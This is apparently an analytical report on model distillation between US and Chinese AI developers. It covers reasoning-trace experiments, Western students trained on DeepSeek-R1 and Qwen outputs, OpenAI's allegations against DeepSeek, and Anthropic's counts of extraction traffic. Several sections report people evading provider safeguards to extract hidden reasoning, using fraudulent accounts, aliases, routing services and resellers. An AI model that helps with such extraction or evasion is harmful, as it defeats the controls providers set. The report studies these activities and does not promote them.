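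The table doesn't fairly compare fixed outputs with feedback, because the student that received feedback had already trained on the fixed outputs and then got extra training. Alibaba didn't report how well the student would have done if the same effort had gone into training on more fixed outputs. Because this feedback requires the teacher's probabilities, the version of distillation that performed best here probably helps a Chinese developer more with making smaller copies of its own best model than with catching up with an American one.

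### Complete traces and summaries

The experiments with traces help to explain why American companies hide them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) mainly describes the company's new safeguards, but it also reports a direct test of how much hiding traces matters. The test compared students trained on complete reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 with students trained on summarised ones.

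The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. 许 reports scores of 80.4% with complete traces and 71.8% with summaries in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

That is a difference of 43 problems, about three times the standard error expected from a benchmark of this size. Luck in the choice of problems is therefore an unlikely explanation, although some of the difference could come from variation between training runs. The teacher scored 88.6%, according to Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*, which took the figure from Anthropic's documentation for the model. If the test conditions were similar, the student scored 8 points below its teacher when trained on complete traces and 17 points below when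 trained on summaries.

Without the student's score before training, we can't tell how much it gained from distillation or what share of that gain is lost when the traces are hidden. The starting scores below are invented, and the rest follows from them and Anthropic's two results.

| If the student started at | Gain from complete traces | Gain from summaries | Share of the gain that summaries keep |
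|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50.4 points | 41.8 points | 83% |
| 50% | 30.4 points | 21.8 points | 72% |
| 70% | 10.4 points | 1.8 points | 17% |

If the student started at 30%, a developer could get most of the benefit from summaries, and hiding the full traces would be a modest obstacle. If it started at 70%, summaries would barely help, and above 71.8% they would have lowered its score. The two scores alone therefore don't show whether hiding the full traces is an important safeguard or a fairly minor one.

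OpenAI reported a similar experiment in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O’Shei (2026) summarises the result in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security work, and those that received exact traces did better than those that received summaries. The gap remained even though the students had also gone through a small amount of reinforcement learning after the supervised fine-tuning, which might have been expected to make up for a poorer start. A serious developer would do far more reinforcement learning, however.

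Both companies have an interest in showing that their hidden traces are valuable, since hiding them inconveniences paying customers. The direction of the result is still easy to believe, because 1,000 traces nearly doubled a student's score on hard mathematics in s1, and that team had no traces of its own to protect. The size of the effect in practice is less certain. Anthropic could give its students perfect copies of Claude's reasoning, while an outsider has to extract it, as the Shanghai group did with o1-mini, and may get an incomplete or inaccurate version. The 80.4% is probably close to the best score an outsider could get from these traces with the same student and the same amount of data.

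### Why the scores don't convert into months

One could try to convert Anthropic's result into time. Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% that November. This six-month gain is almost the same size as the gap between the two students, which might suggest that complete traces are worth six months.

A developer that couldn't get complete traces would try to improve on 71.8% by doing more reinforcement learning, paying engineers to write examples, or using one of its own models as the teacher. Anthropic's comparison leaves out these substitutes, and the counterfactual lag depends on how well they work. If a developer could make up the 8.6 points with one extra month of its own training, complete traces would have saved it a month.

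Nobody appears to have published an experiment that directly measures how many months a stronger teacher saves. Such an experiment would give two teams the same chips, money and base model, let only one of them use Claude, and time how long each took to reach a given score. DeepSeek's comparison on Qwen 32B comes closest, because one copy learned from R1 and the other was trained with reinforcement learning, a realistic alternative. But DeepSeek reported how good the two copies became, not how long its staff took to produce them. Most of that time might have gone into preparing R1's 800,000 examples or into getting reinforcement learning to work.

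The choice of students and tests also limits what these experiments show. The students in the academic and Chinese experiments had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, while leading Chinese developers now train models with more than a trillion. Most were Qwen models that Alibaba had already made strong in mathematics. This probably makes the traces look more useful than they are, because a student that already has the right knowledge needs only a little help to use it. The tests mostly had answers that a computer could check, so they show little about what a teacher adds to writing, research or other work that is hard to grade.

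For the national lag, the most relevant student would be one already close to its teacher. The s1 student initially solved 8 problems to its teacher's 18, which is more like the position of a following developer than a leading one. A leading developer has a smaller gap to close, but its own methods have failed on the problems that remain, so a teacher might add very little or exactly what was missing. Anthropic's student may have been close to its teacher, but confirming this would require its starting score.

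## Western models trained on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen outputs

Western developers distil Chinese models too, and often publish their methods. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with downloadable weights, complete reasoning traces and a licence that let anyone train other models on its outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics. Western groups could therefore distil a model close to the frontier without the obstacles Chinese developers face in obtaining Claude's reasoning traces. The time their models took to catch up with R1 is the nearest available measure of how fast a follower can move with full access to the model it distils.

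### The first five months

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, began a project to reproduce R1 about a week after its release. *Open R1* (2025) reports that by 10 February, three weeks after the release, the team had run R1 on 512 of its own H100 chips and collected 800,000 traces for 400,000 maths problems in a few days. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on 94,000 of the problems that R1 had solved correctly. This student solved 11 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, compared with 13 for the 7-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had released alongside R1.

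In March, Hugging Face added nearly 100,000 programming solutions from R1. A 32-billion-parameter model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and trained on these solutions beat R1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, though neither model would have won a medal.

Matching DeepSeek's small distilled model across several subjects took longer. Hugging Face released OpenR1-Distill-7B on 26 May, 18 weeks after R1, according to the project's log on Ecosyste.ms. Hugging Face had trained the model on 350,000 R1 traces in maths, code and science. Its *OpenR1 Distill 7B* reports that the model scored 52.7% on AIME 2024 and 52.8% on GPQA Diamond, both slightly above DeepSeek's model, but 4.5 points below it on MATH-500.

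So an experienced team with unlimited access to the teacher needed four months to reproduce a small model that DeepSeek had finished before the team began. The team got the traces quickly but was slow to work out how to use them. It found that packing several traces into one training sequence, a routine way to save computing, left its student barely able to solve programming problems.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how best to use traces. Their project's series of 7-billion-parameter students began with an earlier model by the company Bespoke Labs.

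| Student | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | R1 | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| OpenThinker-7B | R1 | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | R1 | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |

Having more examples clearly helped, but some of the gains came from changing where the questions came from. Asking the teacher the same question up to 16 times was an effective way to get more data, and throwing out wrong answers made no significant difference. In s1, by contrast, 1,000 well-chosen questions did almost as well as 59,000.

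The last row uses a different teacher, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. It scored lower than R1 on the tests the team cared about, but student models trained on its outputs did better than those trained on R1's. A developer that loses access to the best model might therefore lose less than one would expect from the rankings, if a slightly weaker model is still available.

### Catching R1 itself

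Most of those student models still performed well below R1, but Nvidia's came much closer in mathematics. For *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) collected 540,000 problems from an online maths forum and 3.2 million solutions, 2.7 million from R1 and the rest from QwQ-32B. They used these to train Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and published the results in April 2025, three months after R1's release. In the table, HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, and the last column covers 975 maths questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts.

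| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024–25 | Humanity's Last Exam, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 66.9% | 51.8% | 39.9% | 4.8% |
| Nvidia's 1.5B student | 61.6% | 49.5% | 39.9% | 5.4% |
| Nvidia's 7B student | 74.8% | 61.2% | 49.7% | 6.6% |
| Nvidia's 32B student | 76.5% | 62.5% | 53.0% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.1% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 10.5% |

Nvidia's largest student model scored within one problem of R1 on each AIME and matched it on HMMT, but R1 had a clearer lead on the hardest questions. The student models' ability was probably real, because an early 14-billion-parameter version won a competition by solving 34 of 50 problems that had never been online.

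These students were all small, began as Qwen models, and covered only mathematics. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes another Nvidia model without these limits, a 253-billion-parameter student that Nvidia made by compressing Llama 3.1 405B, an American model from Meta. Its fine-tuning data included about 3.9 million examples with reasoning traces generated by R1 and about 29 million examples without reasoning.

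After fine-tuning on R1's outputs, Nvidia's model scored 66.4% on GPQA Diamond, five points below R1's 71.5%. Nvidia then used reinforcement learning to raise the score to 76.0%, above R1's. According to *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Nvidia released the model on 7 April, eleven weeks after R1.

Programming scores also kept rising as Nvidia increased the number of coding examples from 25,000 to 736,000, and showed no sign of levelling off.

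### Reading the eleven weeks

R1 came out just over four months after o1-preview, whose traces OpenAI had hidden. If one takes both figures at face value, open traces saved Nvidia about two months compared with DeepSeek. The comparison is very rough because Nvidia also had DeepSeek's published method, so it would have been faster even if it had generated all its own data. OpenAI also disputes that DeepSeek worked without its outputs.

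Nvidia's speed is probably near the best that distillation allows. It could run R1 on its own machines and generate 16 solutions to every maths problem, whereas a Chinese developer using Claude usually gets summaries of the reasoning and can lose its accounts halfway through. Nvidia also had plenty of chips and a large base model that Meta had already trained. The smaller student models had a head start too because, as in s1, they began as Qwen models.

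Small differences in these scores also mean little, and whether a student has "matched" its teacher can depend on who runs the test. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5% on AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's tests, 54.4% in Nvidia's, 51.3% in the OpenThoughts team's and 43.3% in Hugging Face's first attempt.

With those reservations, two to five months seems a reasonable range for how long a developer with nearly perfect access takes to catch up with a fixed teacher on maths, code and science. But the frontier keeps moving, and OpenAI had released o3 by the time Nvidia matched R1 in mathematics. A developer that relied on copying each new American model, with worse access than Nvidia had, could easily end up four to eight months behind, the lag most outside estimates give. A developer that worked independently could also end up that far behind.

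### Larger models with Chinese teachers

Western developers still use Chinese teacher models to train much larger models. In July 2026, Thinking Machines, the American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters. The company trained the base model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on examples from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, before reinforcement learning with more than 30 million attempts. It said the fine-tuning took a small fraction of the computing, but hasn't said how many examples it used.

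The scores below come from Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 87.2% | 77.6% | 63.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.9% | 76.8% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.1% | 80.2% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 86.7% | 70.7% | 56.4% |
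| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 95.0% | 84.6% |

Inkling is about level with Kimi K2.5 on two of these tests and well ahead on the third. Thinking Machines reports that Inkling's reasoning scores kept rising throughout reinforcement learning, but it gives no scores from just after the fine-tuning, so outsiders can't tell how much of Inkling's ability came from Kimi's examples and how much from reinforcement learning. Kimi's examples may have helped mainly by getting the model to the point where some of its own attempts succeeded.

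Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives far more detail. Nvidia trained this 550-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it with a different set of teacher models for each skill.

| Skill | Teachers |
|---|---|
| Searching the web | MiniMax 2.1 and 2.5, GLM 5.1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b |
| Working in a terminal | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Fixing software | MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-Coder-480B |
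| Reasoning at medium length | gpt-oss-120b |

The terminal data alone came to about 370,000 conversations. The only American model in the table, gpt-oss-120b, is open-weight, so Nvidia could use it freely. Nvidia also used Chinese outputs in the earlier stage of training, for which a Qwen3 model wrote 5.4 million summaries of court cases. Nvidia says the finished model is about as accurate as GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6. That looks generous for software work, since Nemotron scores nearly ten points below Kimi K2.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

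### Using the weights instead

A developer can also start from a Chinese model's weights instead of training on its outputs. Downloading Kimi's weights provides all of the model's abilities immediately, including everything Moonshot paid for in pretraining, whereas a developer who trains on Kimi's answers still has to build and train a model and gets only what those answers contain.

US companies also build on Chinese models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that customers could use Tinker, Thinking Machines' service for customising models, on Kimi K2. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists a model for scoring answers called Qwen3-Nemotron-235B, which, judging by its name, Nvidia built on Qwen weights. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers building products on Chinese open models. Hugging Face and OpenThoughts combined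 Qwen weights with R1 or QwQ outputs to make their small student models.

Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a count showing that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Sequoia invests in AI companies and wants American labs to sell them the right to train on frontier outputs, so it has a reason to stress dependence on Chinese models. The count also treats hobbyist experiments and commercial products equally, so it is good evidence that Qwen is popular but weaker evidence of which models the best American products use.

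### No clean American baseline

US open models seem like a natural comparison group for estimating how far Chinese models would lag without distillation. Their developers can't lawfully train on Claude or GPT outputs under the usual terms of use, so their distance from the frontier might indicate the size of that lag. Sequoia makes a similar argument when it attributes a meaningful share of the Chinese advantage over American open models to distillation.

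The trouble is that Nemotron and Inkling had strong teachers too, and the teachers were Chinese. Without them, both models would probably be further behind. If Chinese developers do gain a lot from American outputs, comparing their models with Nemotron would therefore make the gain look smaller than it is. (Differences in money, staff and aims could push the comparison either way.)

Some of Claude's influence may have reached Nemotron indirectly. Anthropic says MiniMax used its exchanges with Claude to target agentic coding and tool use, and Nvidia had MiniMax models write examples of fixing software and searching the web. Nobody has measured how much of a skill remains after two rounds of copying. Other developers can in turn train on Nvidia's data. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model, presented as "sovereign", whose developers trained it on a dataset that Nvidia generated with Qwen and DeepSeek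 models. Anyone who distributes a model trained on that dataset has to follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

The measured lag compares Chinese models with the best US models, which are closed, and nobody has shown that those rely on Chinese outputs. OpenAI had o1 before R1 existed, which suggests that they don't, at least for reasoning. Interconnects points out that frontier labs keep internal models for generating training data, so they have little reason to use weaker models from outside. Claude Fable 5's lead is also hard to explain by copying Chinese models, since it scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model in Thinking Machines' comparison, scored 80.6%.

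This evidence is indirect, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish what they train on. They could be using cheap Chinese models to clean or sort data without outsiders knowing. They can also learn from Chinese research, as Thinking Machines did when it based much of Inkling's design on DeepSeek-V3. But a frontier lab that lost access to Chinese outputs could use its own stronger models instead, while Nvidia would find it much harder to replace MiniMax and DeepSeek. Chinese outputs have therefore probably helped American open models keep up much more than they have advanced the frontier from which China's lag is measured.

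## OpenAI's allegations against DeepSeek and the replies

DeepSeek took four months to follow o1, and Nvidia took eleven weeks to follow R1. Comparing these times makes sense only if DeepSeek worked without OpenAI's outputs, which OpenAI has disputed since about a week after R1 came out. The dispute involves three separate questions: whether people at DeepSeek obtained text from OpenAI's models, whether DeepSeek trained on it, and whether its models were better or earlier as a result. Only the third bears directly on the lag, and it has the least evidence.

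### January 2025

On 27 January 2025, alarm about R1 wiped almost $1 trillion off American technology shares. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Sacks didn't say what the evidence was, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). OpenAI said more cautiously in a public statement that it was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models". It also told the Financial Times that it had found evidence of distillation. Data Center Dynamics noted that the company provided no proof, and AIN (2025) reported that it declined to give details.

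The most concrete claim came from unnamed sources who told Bloomberg that Microsoft's security researchers saw individuals extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. The researchers believed these individuals might be linked to DeepSeek, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, notified OpenAI. The Decoder reported that the two companies then blocked the accounts.

The timing fits the allegation, since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and DeepSeek released V3, the base model for R1, that December. But nobody published the number of accounts, the amount of text, which OpenAI models had produced it, or the reason for linking the accounts to DeepSeek. A customer who sends that many requests could be collecting training data, testing OpenAI's models against its own, or running a product. Proof is hard to get without DeepSeek's internal data, as Nolan (2025)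 explained in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*.

Some later accounts state the allegations more firmly than the original reports did. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, says that OpenAI and Microsoft both claimed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT. But Microsoft had declined to comment, and OpenAI had said publicly only that DeepSeek "may have" done so.

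### What OpenAI told Congress

OpenAI gave a more specific account to the House Select Committee on China, which published a report on DeepSeek in April 2025. According to CyberScoop, an unnamed OpenAI executive wrote that an internal review had found DeepSeek employees getting around safeguards in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs. People in the industry also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had used aliases to buy "dozens" of accounts for leading American models.

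OpenAI added that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to grade responses and to filter and transform training data, according to Claims Journal (2025). This part of the account comes closest to describing use in training. OpenAI could plausibly know it from its own logs, since a request to grade another model's answer has a fairly clear purpose. But the logs can't show whether DeepSeek then used the grade to train R1, used it in an experiment that failed, or never used it.

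The House Select Committee on China (2025) concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation to create its model. This conclusion adds little to the testimony behind it, which came from DeepSeek's American competitors. The report opens with an unnamed US AI executive's view that America's lead was closer to three months than 18, but its summary doesn't say how much distillation contributed to the narrow lead.

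On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee a memo saying that the activity had continued. In passages quoted by The News, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routing services that hid where the requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically "for distillation". Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI also pointed to networks of unauthorised resellers, and said distillation had become more sophisticated despite its attempts to remove users who broke its terms.

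OpenAI described DeepSeek as trying "to free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs". It also warned that models copied in this way often lose the original's safeguards, which matters in areas such as biology and chemistry. Neither claim measures how much DeepSeek benefited. Much of the behaviour the memo describes took place after R1's release, so it is mainly evidence about later models.

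John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, responded that Chinese companies would keep exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". OpenAI has better evidence of access to its models than of training on their outputs, but Moolenaar treats the two as the same.

People connected with DeepSeek probably used OpenAI's models in ways OpenAI didn't allow. OpenAI can see how accounts on its service are used, its claims stayed consistent over a year, and Microsoft's researchers reportedly noticed something similar. However, OpenAI has a commercial interest in the accusation, since DeepSeek gives away models that compete with its paid ones, and outsiders can't check how OpenAI identified the people involved.

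### DeepSeek's replies

DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to Bloomberg in January 2025, or to Reuters, which asked about the memo a year later. DeepSeek's most detailed answers came with the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025.

One of DeepSeek's replies concerns the pretraining of V3-Base, the stage before any fine-tuning. DeepSeek wrote, "we exclusively use plain web pages and e-books, without incorporating any synthetic data". Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces the passage, which adds that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. V3-Base may therefore have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek said it did not intentionally include synthetic text from OpenAI in the cooldown, the last part of pretraining, for which developers usually save their best data.

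Gibney (2025) reports in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that DeepSeek told Nature's reviewers R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had been trained on whatever AI-written text was on the web. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the R1 paper, couldn't be certain of this but told Gibney that other labs' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's examples.

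Peer review makes these statements somewhat more credible, because DeepSeek made them on the record to specialists who could question its method. But the reviewers couldn't verify them, since DeepSeek hasn't published its training data.

The statements also cover only the text used to train V3-Base and the source of R1's reasoning examples. They don't address OpenAI's claims about grading and filtering, or its claim that DeepSeek employees extracted reasoning from OpenAI's models. Both companies' accounts could be true if DeepSeek's staff collected o1's reasoning to study it or compare it with R1's, but never trained R1 on it.

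### ChatGPT's text on the open web

ChatGPT's answers can enter training data by accident, as DeepSeek describes. Since late 2022 people have posted them on forums, blogs and question-and-answer sites, usually without a label. Software called a crawler downloads these pages along with billions of others. The developer then removes duplicates, spam and badly written text, but ChatGPT's answers tend to remain because they are fluent and well organised. Tools for detecting AI text make too many mistakes to remove them all.

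Training on such a page works the same way as training on an answer bought through an API, and the amounts could be large. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. As a hypothetical example, if ChatGPT had written 0.1% of them, that would be 14.8 billion, about 100 times as many as in the largest dataset in the Berkeley imitation study.

Text picked up this way is probably much less useful than text that a developer requests, since the Berkeley team's student models gained far more from targeted examples than from general conversations. Web pages contain answers to whatever people happened to ask, mostly from older models. They would have contained very little of o1's reasoning, because OpenAI hid it.

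Accidental intake of OpenAI output from the web is therefore a reasonable explanation for some similarities between DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's, possibly including V3's tendency to identify itself as ChatGPT. If R1's reasoning turned out to match o1's hidden traces closely, accidental intake would be a poor explanation for the match. It also gives DeepSeek little advantage over its competitors, who crawl the same web, and OpenAI can't stop it by closing accounts.

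### The terms of use

OpenAI's terms prohibit customers from using its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", as Windows Central quotes them, but they don't prohibit all distillation. In the February memo, OpenAI accepted that distillation has legitimate uses but said it did not allow "imitation frontier AI models", according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. A company that uses GPT's answers to train a small model for sorting its customers' emails is probably within the rules.

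Breaking these terms is a breach of contract, which American politicians often describe as theft. Bahrad Sokhansanj disputes that description in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), an essay first published by Lawfare. Copyright doesn't protect a model's output without enough human authorship, and trade secret law is a poor fit for answers that any customer can get. Sokhansanj explains that using false identities or evading a ban is more serious and could break American computer crime law.

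Sokhansanj's view of trade secrets, set out in a July 2026 essay, depends partly on distillers getting only ordinary answers. The essay says the case would be different if they could obtain complete hidden reasoning, but finds no evidence that they can. OpenAI had already told Congress otherwise. In September 2026, the same month as a US government advisory on distillation, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning. The report makes the 2025 claim about o1 easier to believe, but it isn't evidence about how DeepSeek trained R1, because the earliest activity OpenAI saw was in July 2026, almost 18 months after R1's release.

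Many people had little sympathy for OpenAI's complaint. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole* makes the objection in its title. News organisations and authors were already suing OpenAI for training on their work without permission. Value the Markets' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* quotes Lutz Finger, a technology investor who teaches at Cornell, calling it "ironic — or even hypocritical" for large technology companies to object to distillation.

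American companies also distil one another's models. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

The objection is a good reason not to treat OpenAI as uniquely wronged, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs or gained from doing so. If anything, Musk's testimony makes it more likely that DeepSeek did at least some distillation, because it suggests the practice is normal.

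### From access to benefit

The evidence that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of US models is mostly indirect. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had probably distilled a model such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, given the incentives and the methods available. That is a sensible guess about a company in DeepSeek's position, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek did it.

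In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had benefited from distilling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The story, which Deccan Chronicle carried as *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), identifies the teacher and student models more precisely than OpenAI's earlier public allegations had. But "benefited" could mean anything from slightly better answers to months of saved work.

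Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, reviewed the public evidence in her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She found strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but said it wasn't clear how much this boosted Chinese AI. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers follow American ones so quickly.

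CNAS is more confident that distillation matters. It argues that companies in such a competitive market would be making a remarkable strategic error if they kept distilling without benefiting. Their continued distillation is good evidence that it helps, but weak evidence that it helps a lot, because the text is so cheap. OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens for Sol, so a billion tokens cost $30,000. Even with the cost of resellers and blocked accounts, a developer could reasonably pay that to save a few days.

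CNAS points out that outside analysts can't measure the benefit of distillation directly, because they don't have DeepSeek's starting model or the distilled data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

DeepSeek made an earlier version of R1, called R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on example answers. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, and R1 scored 79.8%. If DeepSeek's account of its training is accurate, R1 would have been nearly as good at this kind of mathematics without any reasoning traces from o1.

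The later stages, which included fine-tuning on examples, made much more difference elsewhere. R1-Zero scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, while R1 scored 87.6%. On LiveCodeBench, the score rose from 50.0% to 65.9%. Bought answers or grades would have been most useful in those stages. If OpenAI's outputs sped up R1's development, they probably did more to make it a good general assistant than to produce the mathematical reasoning that made it famous.

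## Anthropic's traffic counts and the US government advisory

The accusations about R1 included no count of the text DeepSeek had supposedly collected. Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to Claude in China, published counts for several Chinese developers three times in 2026: in a February post, a June letter to two US senators, and a September report on misuse of its models.

### Three sets of figures

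In February, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek. In its June letter, it attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that the letter went to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren ahead of a hearing on AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the September counts, some of which are much larger.

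| Published | Developer | Exchanges (more than) | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | 13 million | not given | – |
| February | Moonshot | 3.4 million | not given | – |
| February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | not given | – |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
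| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| September | Z.ai (Zhipu) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Each daily average is the count divided by the length of its period, with May to July taken as 92 days. The periods differ so much that DeepSeek's September total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Anthropic may have picked DeepSeek's busiest fortnight, so that average may not hold for the rest of the year.

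The two Alibaba counts both cover 1 May to 5 June, so their sum of 180 million counts some exchanges twice. If Alibaba's traffic ran at a steady rate during the period in the June letter, about 23 million of the letter's 28.8 million exchanges also belong to the September count, and the total from 22 April to the end of July is about 157 million. For the two counts to agree, Alibaba would have had to send about 2.3 million exchanges a day after 5 June. That's possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic may also have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it wrote to the senators.

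Z.ai's figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in one part of Z.ai's operation over ten days in June, and more than 3 million for the whole company in the same period. Added together, the two counts would exceed the 3.4 million that Anthropic gives for 17 days, so the smaller number is probably part of the larger one.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges for four companies. This is apparently the sum of February's 16 million and June's 28.8 million, which can be added because the two periods can't overlap. But SCSP published the total in October, when Anthropic's September figures had already made it far too low. SCSP warns that the counts are the provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

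### From exchanges to tokens

An exchange can be one short question or a long piece of programming work, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of the amount of text. In Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them by February. That would be roughly 8 to 20 times the 20 billion tokens in the supervised fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on. Lambert thought it would be very reasonable to make Olmo's set ten times larger, so a developer could plausibly use this much text.

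The same assumption gives these totals for September.

| Developer | Tokens | Multiple of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion | 76 to 189 |
| Moonshot | 230 to 575 billion | 12 to 29 |
| DeepSeek | 121 to 303 billion | 6 to 15 |
| Z.ai | 34 to 85 billion | 2 to 4 |
| Xiaomi | 4 to 10 billion | 0.2 to 0.5 |

These numbers probably overestimate the amount of useful text. When a model works through a long programming task, the software usually resends the whole conversation with every request. If a session has 50 exchanges and each adds 1,000 tokens of new text, the first exchange contains 1,000 tokens and the last contains 50,000. The average is 25,500, just above the top of Lambert's range. The exchanges total almost 1.3 million tokens, but only 50,000 of those are distinct text, and some of that text is the developer's own code rather than Claude's writing.

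If a typical exchange adds only 1,000 new tokens, Alibaba collected about 150 billion tokens, DeepSeek 12 billion and Xiaomi 0.4 billion. The estimate for Alibaba ranges from 150 billion to 3.8 trillion, a factor of 25, and Anthropic hasn't published the token counts that would narrow it. Even the low figure is more than seven times the size of Olmo 3's set. Alibaba had enough text for a very large fine-tuning run under almost any assumption, but whether DeepSeek and Z.ai did depends on how long their exchanges were.

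### How Anthropic identifies a developer

These companies used false accounts and resellers, so Anthropic has to work out who was behind the requests. It looks for things that many accounts share, such as IP addresses, payment methods and timing, and examines the information attached to each request. In February it said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It checked MiniMax's activity against the company's public product plans. In some cases other companies had seen the same users on their own services.

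The traffic was also too heavy and too repetitive to come from ordinary customers. Anthropic describes hundreds of accounts sending variations on one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. When Alibaba's traffic peaked, its roughly 3,500 accounts averaged more than 800 exchanges each per day.

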